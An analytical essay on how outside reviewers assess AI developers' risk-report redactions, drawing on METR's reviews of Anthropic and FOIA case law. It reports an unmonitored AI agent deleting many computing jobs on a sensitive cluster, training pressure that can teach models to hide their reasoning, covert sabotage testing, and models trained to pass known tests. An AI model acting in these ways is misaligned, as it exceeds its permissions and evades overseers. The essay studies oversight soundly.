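Nothing suggests that Anthropic misreported the survey deliberately. It gave METR the information that exposed the error, and it had already published the five initial answers in the model's system card. METR found Anthropic's summaries of the survey and of its internal monitoring generally consistent with what it learned privately. METR also had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, though it had seen only summaries of those conversations. Still, one respondent in 16 is a noticeable share, and the argument relied heavily on the survey.

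METR had bigger complaints than the error. It thought the survey was too small, its answers were too coarse, and its wording might have nudged employees toward reassuring answers. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests and months of public use had given it other reasons to think Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research.

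### Gaps that METR found by asking questions

METR noted in May that the section relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring and the survey. It did not review whether Anthropic should have published that evidence, and in March it had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave out things Anthropic had told it privately. METR's four criteria apply only to redactions, so they don't cover most of what Anthropic left out.

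METR learned of several gaps and errors anyway, through its questions and correspondence.

| What was missing or wrong | Effect on Anthropic's case | How METR learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Training may have put more than negligible pressure on how Claude writes out its reasoning (2025) | Weakened it | Anthropic checked again when METR asked for details |
| A scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking failed on 4 percent of them (March 2026) | Weakened it slightly, though staff then made a basic check of those tasks | Private correspondence |
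| A test of covert sabotage had flaws, so Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported (March 2026) | Helped it slightly, but raised doubts about other tests | Private correspondence |
| One survey respondent never directly answered the key question (May 2026) | Weakened it slightly | Private correspondence |

The redactions didn't cover any of these. Anthropic also doesn't seem to have been trying to conceal them, since it disclosed all of them to METR, and the flawed sabotage test had made its model look more dangerous than it probably was.

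The 2025 case matters most because Anthropic itself was mistaken. Training pressure on a model's reasoning can teach the model to conceal what it is doing, as OpenAI had feared with o1. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

The wider problem persisted in several later models. In passages Zvi quotes from the August 2026 report, Anthropic estimates that between 0.2 and 5.1 percent of those models' training episodes had exposed the reasoning in this way. It adds that it had believed it had removed almost all the causes, but then found more. Anthropic didn't know this in 2025, so no redaction rule could have forced the company to disclose it then.

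METR has a partial remedy for omissions. In 2025 it gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way meant to silently reduce a dangerous capability. Another was that Anthropic had shared everything else that researchers would consider essential to judging how dangerous the model could be. A company that answers such a list can't omit a fact without giving a false answer.

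METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the company's answers to the checklist, and got permission to interview some who had not yet seen them. It had done only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. It also asked whether anyone had used the company's whistleblowing channels to report a problem with the risk report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of sabotage-related violations of its safety policy. The public can read the checklist's questions but not Anthropic's answers, so readers depend on METR's judgment of them.

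### The incident that Anthropic redacted in full

Anthropic redacted an entire incident from its August 2026 report. It also had a Claude model review the draft and published the review, which gives readers some idea of the incident's importance.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal chat channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. Claude judged the draft candid and largely faithful, but said one section was more reassuring than the full record supported and relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training that had repeatedly failed. It also said the redacted incident was among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models were behaving as intended. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and that "the public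 record is poorer for its absence".

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. The Next Web reports no similar statement about the incident. If Claude was right, the redaction was material and broader than it needed to be, but that alone wouldn't make it a pretext. Describing the incident might have exposed a weakness that Anthropic had not yet fixed, or an outside organization that didn't want to be named. Even an abstracted account can reveal more than its author expects if readers can combine it with other details.

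Embarrassment could also explain the redaction, but the rest of the report makes that less obvious. Anthropic disclosed that an unmonitored AI agent had deleted a large number of computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and that a misconfigured filter had let in training data that Anthropic had meant to exclude, over several generations of models. Zvi raised the possibility that the redacted incident was worse, and made his favorable view of the report conditional on the redactions not changing the picture much.

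Anthropic also withheld information about some weaknesses in its safeguards to keep it out of search indexes and training data. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, calls this decision reasonable but still a loss of transparency. Part of the concern is that a future AI model could learn about the weaknesses in training. That would be a reason to keep the information off the internet, but not to withhold it from a reviewer who can read it in private.

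### Who can demand an outside review

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a risk report. It had not done so when the August report came out, and Zvi thought it should, at least for the next one. Webull reports that Anthropic's updated policy also lets the company split the review of unredacted text among several outside reviewers. This could match each passage with a reviewer who understands it and limit how much any one reviewer could leak. But perhaps nobody outside the company would read the whole document, and a contradiction between two chapters would be easier to miss.

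METR (2026) lists METR's reviews of two sections of the August report, one on misalignment (reviewed October 20) and one on automated research (reviewed November 5). Zvi's reference places the redacted incident in the misalignment section, so the October review is the first place to look for an outside opinion on it.

One review appeared more than nine weeks after the report, and the other nearly twelve weeks after. Because a new risk report is due every three to six months, an outside review can appear shortly before the next report replaces the one it covers. In 2025, by contrast, METR's comments reached Anthropic in time to improve the public version.

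### An AI reviewing its own maker

Claude opened its review by disclosing a conflict of interest, since it was a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. Anthropic had trained the reviewer, written its instructions and decided what it could read. Training could have made Claude too lenient toward the company. It could also have taught Claude to produce criticism that sounds independent but does the company little harm. The review took 24 minutes, and an outsider can't tell how much of the internal record Claude examined.

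Even so, the review has some value. Anthropic had little to gain from publishing a complaint that it had hidden something important, and it accepted that the complaint was fair. It also admits in the public report that its data filters failed, which supports another of the criticisms. Zvi, who had read only the public text, also worried that Anthropic's tests might be less reliable than it claimed. But nobody can confirm Claude's judgment about the incident from the public text alone.

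Claude could also compare the draft with what employees had written to one another, which is difficult for a visiting reviewer to do. It reported that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the official level of misalignment risk, and that the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company". A search like this might find omissions that METR wouldn't know to ask about.

The model's review would be more convincing if the company committed in advance to publishing whatever the model wrote. Otherwise it could run several reviews and publish the mildest one. A model from another developer would have a different conflict of interest, but Anthropic might reasonably hesitate to give a competitor's system access to its internal messages.

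### How much the reviews can prove

METR works under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checks its reviews for confidential information before METR publishes them. The check is reasonable, since a careless review could reveal text the company had redacted. Anthropic made no changes to the 2025 review. In March 2026, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. METR said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

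For the March and May 2026 reviews, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. There is no sign that it used the veto to soften METR's conclusions, and in May METR published its view that the evidence in the report was inadequate. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. The veto could still influence a reviewer even if Anthropic never uses it. METR wants to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future.

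METR also has reason to be restrained because it depends on companies for access to their models and documents. A reviewer in that position might write that a redaction label could be "more appropriate" rather than accuse the company of lying. Readers can't tell whether METR has softened its criticisms in this way, but the detail in them is evidence against it, as is METR's decision to publish its reviews of both the original and revised versions of the 2026 reports. METR also promised another update if Anthropic made further changes that affected its opinion.

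METR's lack of expertise is a more serious limit on what its reviews can show about information hazards. It did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and it acknowledged in May that it lacked expertise in these weapons and in cybersecurity. Its reviews of the August report were also limited to other sections. Hazard redactions are most likely to be genuine in the sections on chemical and biological weapons, but an ordinary reader would also find false ones hardest to question there. METR's favorable findings are therefore little evidence about redactions in those sections.

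Letting more people read the unredacted text also creates a security risk. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An organization that holds several companies' unredacted reports is still an attractive target, and a developer could in good faith cite that as a reason to share less with it.

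Anthropic also volunteered for these reviews. A company that expected an outside reviewer to find false labels would have had good reason not to volunteer, so the results can't be extended to developers that haven't invited outside review.

### Other developers

The nearest equivalent covering other companies is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one.

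The companies had less control over this report than Anthropic had over METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which reproduces METR's announcement, METR needed the companies' approval to disclose their unpublished evidence, but they had no editorial control. A company could therefore keep unpublished evidence out of the report but couldn't change METR's conclusion.

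METR also stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information from any of the four companies had been important to its conclusions. This gives readers some idea of how much the redactions mattered without revealing any secrets, and a reviewer could add a similar statement to almost any report. It would be less useful if the exceptions were numerous or vague.

But the statement concerns METR's own report, not what Google, Meta or OpenAI removed from the safety documents they published themselves. In October 2026, METR described a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring that found new vulnerabilities, but the test didn't examine whether OpenAI had given true reasons for withholding information. METR's list of publications includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports but no review of another developer's redactions.

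## Tests that separate a hazard from a pretext

A reviewer who can read a redacted passage still has to decide whether the stated reason for redacting it is true. American judges have long faced a similar problem in lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records and requires the agency to release them unless it can show that one of nine exemptions applies. Judges have good tools for testing such claims, and most of the tools would work on an AI risk report. But judges seldom apply them rigorously when an agency cites national security.

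### An index of what is missing

Robert Vaughn, a law professor, wanted the government's evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The government's only evidence about the contents was an official's statement that, in his opinion, the evaluations were exempt from disclosure. The statement did not describe them. Wilkey (1973), in *Vaughn v. Rosen*, objected that only the side holding the documents can say with confidence what they contain. The appeals court required agencies to itemize what they withhold and match each reason to the part of the document it covers.

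The resulting list, a *Vaughn index*, is meant to let a judge rule on documents without reading them. For a risk report, it would give the subject and length of each redaction, the stated ground, and the harm the developer expects from publication. Suppose the invented developer with four redactions had to write an entry for the one that hides its skipped test. "Testing detail removed for public safety" would not be enough, because the developer would have to specify whether the detail is a method, a result or a departure from the testing schedule. It would be hard to argue that disclosing a departure from the schedule is dangerous, and anyone with the full text could tell that calling it a method was a lie.

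California's SB 53 already requires a rudimentary index of redactions, but no official has the job of sending back a bad entry.

Even with a judge in charge, an index can become a formality. Perlin (2020), in *Defense and Deference*, cites the legal scholar Margaret Kwoka's finding that many indexes consist of stock phrases. The two sides then argue about whether the index is detailed enough and may never address whether the document is exempt. Courts have also treated the index as a reason to deny requesters the usual right to demand other evidence, such as internal emails, which would be a serious loss in a dispute about pretext.

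An index can also reveal the secret it describes. The court in *Hayden v. National Security Agency/Central Security Service* recognized that publishing the itemization could cause the very harm to security that the exemption is meant to prevent. An AI developer could deal with this by publishing a short index and giving the reviewer a fuller one.

Neither version would list anything the developer had left out of its draft. Government agencies can sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, which lawyers call a *Glomar response*. The agency must defend that refusal in court if the requester sues, whereas a developer that silently omits a test result may never have to defend the omission.

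### Private reading and partial release

In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not check an agency's claim that it had properly classified a document. Congress overturned that ruling a year later, over President Ford's veto. Judges may now read any disputed record in private, and they are supposed to decide for themselves whether it is exempt from disclosure. Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt part.

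A confidential reading of withheld documents can expose weak secrecy claims that an index of those documents would not. In 1981 the *Washington Post* requested records about the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, and the dispute grew to cover 2,000 documents. Seven years into the lawsuit, a court-appointed expert read a sample and questioned some of the secrecy claims. The Defense Department reconsidered and released many documents, including the text of an Associated Press news report. Perlin points out that neither the department's sworn statements nor its index had revealed that it was withholding published news.

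In a later case, the *Miami Herald* and its reporter Carol Rosenberg challenged redactions in emails about the Guantánamo prison. The judge read the emails privately and upheld some redactions but not others, according to a summary by Midpage (2018), a legal research service. In one example from the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption for classified information, the judge found that the government had properly classified information about the detainees' health and their transfers to other countries, but not about their reactions to the news that they were moving.

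The duty to release separable text might help readers of AI reports more than any other rule, because a developer could no longer use one hazardous sentence to justify hiding a whole page. SB 53 allows only "necessary" redactions, which could support the same duty, but the act doesn't state it explicitly.

### Foreseeable harm

Since 2016, an agency that withholds a record under most exemptions must also reasonably foresee that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects. The leading case concerns FBI records about a 2007 deception, in which an agent posed as an Associated Press employee to get a student who had made bomb threats to click on a link that would reveal his location. After the deception became public in 2014, news organizations requested the records, and the FBI withheld some of them as internal deliberations.

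Millett (2021), in *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI*, held that the government had not shown foreseeable harm for several of these documents. The FBI also had not tried to separate the releasable parts of one set of comments. According to *D.C. Circuit: FOIA's 'foreseeable harm' standard has teeth*, an article by the group that brought the case, the court wanted a concrete explanation of how disclosure "would", not "could", impair deliberations. Fear of embarrassment was not enough. The court also noted that the FBI's sworn statement was almost identical to one it had filed in another case in 2009, before the foreseeable-harm rule existed.

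The Reporters Committee's victory on appeal may not have led to the release of many files. The Department of Justice's *The Reps. Comm. for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2022) records that when the case returned to the trial court, the judge found the government's explanations sufficient and ruled in its favor. The appeals court had also sided with the FBI on some emails because their subject made the harm from disclosure clear.

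Requiring proof that disclosure "would" cause harm is too strict for AI hazards. Publishing the missing step in a pathogen protocol would probably not lead to an attack, because few people want to carry one out and fewer are able to, but it would still be reckless. According to the Department of Justice's guide, an agency withholding classified information only has to show that harm "could reasonably be expected", and courts accept that any such forecast is partly speculative. A sensible rule would let AI developers withhold text even if they are unsure whether anyone will attack, but require them to explain how the text would help an attacker.

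Developers should also explain the harm without waiting for a lawsuit. Agencies don't have to prepare a Vaughn index until someone sues, but since 2022 they have been instructed to address foreseeable harm in their reply to the requester, according to FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard*. An AI developer could similarly put a sentence about the harm beside each redaction.

### How far judges defer

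Perlin tested whether the quality of the government's explanation affects who wins. The study covers 106 rulings on classified records and grades the government's sworn statements from 0 (clearly inadequate) to 3 (clearly adequate). Judges upheld secrecy in 16 of the 21 cases with clearly inadequate statements (76 percent) and in 35 of the 41 cases with clearly adequate ones (85 percent).

The difference was not statistically significant, and Perlin concludes that quality made no measurable difference. But the samples are small, and a rough calculation from these figures can't rule out that a good explanation improves the government's chances by as much as 30 percentage points. The grades are also partly a matter of judgment, although ten students who graded a random set gave the same scores on average. The small sample can't explain away the finding that judges usually accepted statements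 that fell below their own standard, when they could have asked for better ones. The records may still have been rightly withheld, since an agency can explain a real secret badly.

Requesters rarely win these cases. *[Dis-]Informing the People's Discretion* (Mart and Ginsburg, 2014) examined decisions in Washington, D.C., from 1974 to 2012. Perlin reports that, by the study's count, requesters won at least partly in six of 163 trial court rulings on classified records. The best predictor of disclosure was who the parties were. Mart and Ginsburg suggest that judges overestimate the risk of disclosure and fear the consequences of a mistake. They also describe a "secrecy heuristic", the tendency to consider information more accurate if it is secret.

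The appeals panel for classified documents, by contrast, has often overruled agencies. The panel and the courts handle different documents, so their records aren't directly comparable. But the panel's members read the full text and belong to the classification system, while judges mostly rely on the agency's description. A reviewer of AI disclosures should probably work more like the panel.

Judges seem less deferential about commercial labels. *FOIA Court Case Update* (Heise and Huff, 2026) summarizes two rulings that illustrate this but don't prove it. In March 2025 a court let the State Department withhold the names of countries that shared information poorly, because naming them could damage relations. In July an appeals court refused to treat federal contractors' reports on the race and sex of their workers as commercial information. If reviewers of AI disclosures behaved the same way,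 developers would have another reason to prefer the safety label.

### Questions for a reviewer

The most basic test is to ask who could do what harm with the text that they can't do now. A developer with a real hazard can usually describe a particular kind of attacker, where they would get stuck, and how the passage would help them. One with a pretext is more likely to say that "malicious actors" could "misuse" the information. But honest employees use stock phrases too, especially when busy. Some real hazards also look harmless at first. In 2017 a court accepted that revealing what the FBI paid for a phone-hacking tool, and who sold it, could make it harder to get into terrorists' phones.

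Perlin would also ask the developer to estimate the probability of harm. Secrecy levels such as Secret and Top Secret rank how bad the harm would be but not how likely it is, and a frightening enough scenario can seem to justify secrecy even when it is very unlikely. A reviewer couldn't verify the estimates, but could compare them across passages and question the developer if they seem higher for passages that reflect badly on it.

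The developer should also know whether the information is already public. An honest developer will have searched, and will either restore the text or explain what the report adds, such as confirmation that a rumored jailbreak works. A developer that wants the passage hidden for another reason may not have searched, or may insist that prior publication doesn't matter. The information's age also matters. Heise and Huff describe a judge who gave little weight to fears of witness tampering in a 30-year-old murder case, because the government had already disclosed its witnesses and evidence. But a reviewer can go wrong with this test when old information reveals something current. One court let the National Security Agency withhold records of a program that had ended, because the agency might still be using the same techniques.

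A third test is to offer the developer a summary that states the safety-relevant fact but leaves out the hazardous details. An honest developer should accept a good summary or suggest a better one, but a developer that is hiding the fact itself will find this difficult, because any accurate summary would reveal it. The reviewer should write the first draft, because a developer could offer something like "we completed testing in line with our processes", which is safe to publish but uninformative. The test fails for an idea hazard, where the general fact is itself dangerous.

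A reviewer can also check whether the developer has published equally hazardous material when the results were reassuring. Suppose it described a biology test in detail last year, when the model failed it, and redacted the same description this year, when the model passed. The description is about as useful to an attacker in both years. A developer acting in good faith may have tightened its rules after consulting specialists, and could show the reviewer the new rule and its date. If the rule dates from the week after the bad result, the reviewer should be suspicious. But a company shouldn't have to repeat a careless disclosure to prove its consistency. The check also misses companies that redact everything, since they would pass it easily.

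The last question, who asked for the removal, is the only one directly about motive. A biosecurity specialist's dated note would support the safety claim, while a sales team's request to "find a safety reason" would almost prove it was a pretext, as an internal presentation did in the Bayer case. Most answers will be less clear. Lawyers may enter all the redactions in the final document, whoever proposed them, and a product manager may be the first to notice a real hazard. Specialists can also be over-cautious, and a developer that expects the question can have one sign off on everything. The reviewer should look at the comments on earlier drafts as well as the final approval.

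A developer's answer to one question shouldn't settle whether a redaction is a pretext. Suppose that 100 of 300 hazard redactions are pretexts and 200 are honest, and that developers reject every summary the reviewer offers for 80 percent of the pretexts and 20 percent of the honest redactions. The reviewer will then get 120 refusals, 80 of them for pretexts. A refusal raises the chance of a pretext from one in three to two in three, and an acceptance lowers it to one in nine. Nobody has measured the real rates, and developers would learn to give better answers once they knew the questions.

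### A passage sorted part by part

Suppose a developer has replaced the following paragraph with the words "removed for public safety". The paragraph is invented, and its dangerous part is only described.

The developer had 40 volunteers without laboratory training use the model to plan a step in the production of a dangerous virus. Of these, 26 produced a workable plan, compared with 9 of another 40 who had only a search engine. The protocol follows, with the virus, the materials and the most useful prompts. The paragraph also explains the specific weakness that kept the filter from blocking the conversations. The developer ran the test in March, five weeks after it released the model, although it had promised in its framework to run it before release.

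| Part | Use to an attacker | What readers lose without it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | High, since it supplies methods and prompts | Some ability to judge the test | Withhold, but publish the number of volunteers, the comparison group and the scoring rule |
| Score | Low, though it shows that the model helps | The main finding | Publish the totals but not a breakdown that points to the hardest step |
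| Failed safeguard | High until the developer fixes it | Whether the protections work | Publish that it failed, and withhold how until the fix is in place |
| Date of the test | None | Whether the developer kept its promise | Publish |

The protocol is a real hazard, and the reviewer should leave it out even if the developer also has commercial reasons to want it omitted. Whether to publish the score is less clear, because it might draw an attacker to this model. But the public can't judge the risk without it, and a risk report that omits evidence of substantial help with a biological weapon fails its purpose. If the filter's design is also a trade secret, the developer should say so separately, so that readers don't expect the design to be published once the weakness is fixed.

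The late test date is embarrassing for the developer but not hazardous. Someone planning an attack in June gains nothing from learning that the test took place in March instead of January. Readers, however, can see from the date that the model was on sale for five weeks before the developer knew how much it could help with this step.

In the public version, the developer could state that it tested the model five weeks after release, contrary to its framework. It could also report that 26 of 40 novices produced a workable plan with the model's help, compared with 9 of 40 without it, and that a safeguard failed. It would then explain that it left out the protocol and the details of the failure because they would help an attacker.

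The original redaction doesn't prove a pretext, because an over-cautious employee may have seen the protocol and cut the whole paragraph without noticing the date. The reviewer would learn more by proposing the public version. If the developer agrees at once, over-caution is the more likely explanation. If it agrees to publish the score and the failed safeguard but insists that disclosing the date would endanger the public, the reviewer should ask for the emails.

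### When hiding a weakness protects little

The developer might want to keep the filter's weakness secret indefinitely, even after repairing it. Computer security specialists would mostly advise against that. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) reviews why the field rejected *security by obscurity*, the idea that hiding how a system works is enough to protect it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military system should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. A good cipher keeps messages secret even from people who know exactly how it works, as long as they don't have the key.

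Keeping a flaw secret doesn't remove it, and an attacker may find it independently. Anyone with an account can try thousands of wordings on an AI model's filter and see which get through. Secrecy also keeps out researchers who might have found the flaw first and helped to fix it. Hall and colleagues add that relying on secrecy can give a developer a false sense of security. Software companies once answered reports of flaws with legal threats, but many now pay people to find flaws.

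The full version of the paper uses the history of anonymized data as an example. Organizations removed names from census records, film-viewing histories and student data and then published them, although some experts doubted the method. Practice began to change only after researchers published attacks that identified people in such datasets. This history also shows a risk of disclosure, because nobody could take back data that was already public.

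Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system's design can make an attacker's work harder, and they don't recommend publishing everything. They object mainly to using secrecy as the chief protection. The usual practice is *coordinated disclosure*, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately to the developer and publishes it after allowing time for a fix. The filter's weakness in the invented paragraph would be handled the same way.

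This argument is weakest for biology. A company can patch a filter in days, but a vaccine against a new virus takes far longer to make and distribute. The full version notes a suggestion that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security for this reason. It also notes that publishing how developers measure safety can let a developer train a model to do well on a known test without making it safer. That could justify withholding the exact test questions, but readers would still need to know what the test measures.

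A reviewer can ask whether a safeguard would still work if attackers knew how it was built. If the developer says no, it may have a good reason for the redaction, but it has also admitted that the safeguard depends on a secret that thousands of users can try to uncover. The risk report should probably disclose that dependence.

### The mosaic argument

A developer might argue that the date, though harmless alone, could be dangerous when combined with other facts. Government lawyers call this the *mosaic theory*, and American courts have largely accepted it. The argument is sometimes sound. The Department of Justice's guide describes a ruling that protected cryptographic information from 1934 because it could help an enemy read more sensitive documents in the same code. In an AI report, one table might show which laboratory step the model helps with most, and a footnote elsewhere might name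 the virus. AI models probably make such details easier to combine, since an attacker can ask one to search a long report for them.

The argument that harmless facts may become dangerous when combined can justify hiding anything. A hundred such facts form 4,950 pairs, and a reviewer can't show that every pair is safe, let alone every larger group. The agency also claims that only it can judge how the facts fit together. If judges accept that, they have no basis for rejecting any particular request for secrecy.

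The reviewer can test the argument by asking the developer, in confidence, to identify the other pieces and what they would reveal together. The developer can easily answer for the virus and the laboratory step, and redacting only one of the two may be enough. For the date, the developer would have to describe something an attacker could do by combining "March" with other facts. It might reply that the date reveals a habit of releasing models before testing them, so attackers would know to strike early. But that habit is also what the public most needs to know about, and the developer can remove the danger by testing its next model on time.

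A detail that is harmless today might become dangerous once a future paper supplies the missing piece. A developer can't name a piece that doesn't exist yet, but a reviewer should still give this worry some weight in biology, where publication is permanent. It deserves much less weight in a dispute about dates or staffing.

### Expertise and leaks

Judges often defer to agencies because they feel unqualified to predict harm to national security. They have a point, since someone who has never worked in a laboratory shouldn't decide whether a protocol is safe to publish. But Perlin argues that expertise doesn't make an agency neutral, because officials under pressure to prevent attacks tend to undervalue openness. An AI developer's specialists are in a similar position and may also own shares in the company.

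Only the protocol in the invented paragraph needs a biologist to check it. The filter needs a security engineer, a statistician can check the score, and anyone can compare the test date with the release date. Dividing the work this way means the reviewer has to trust the developer on fewer questions. If independent specialists disagree about a serious and irreversible hazard, it is reasonable to leave the text out and disclose that they disagreed.

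Finding those specialists will take money and time. Court-appointed experts in secrecy cases need security clearances, and the two sides can fight over who pays them and whether to accept them. A lawsuit that takes seven years to reach its expert is too slow a model for reviewing a risk report that the developer will replace within months. Hattingh's proposed review by a state attorney general would need specialists on call before the first dispute.

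The risk of leaks is the stronger objection. If, for illustration, each reader independently had a 1 percent chance of leaking the protocol, the chance of a leak would be about 5 percent with five readers and 18 percent with twenty. The actual risk also grows with each reader, and a leak could be catastrophic. So as few people as possible should read the most dangerous text, preferably on the developer's premises and without keeping a copy.

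That precaution doesn't justify refusing a review of the rest. The reviewer could start with a copy that omits only the protocol, and would see the late date on the first reading. If several hundred employees can already open the document, one more careful reader adds little danger, and the developer should explain why it trusts them but not the reviewer.
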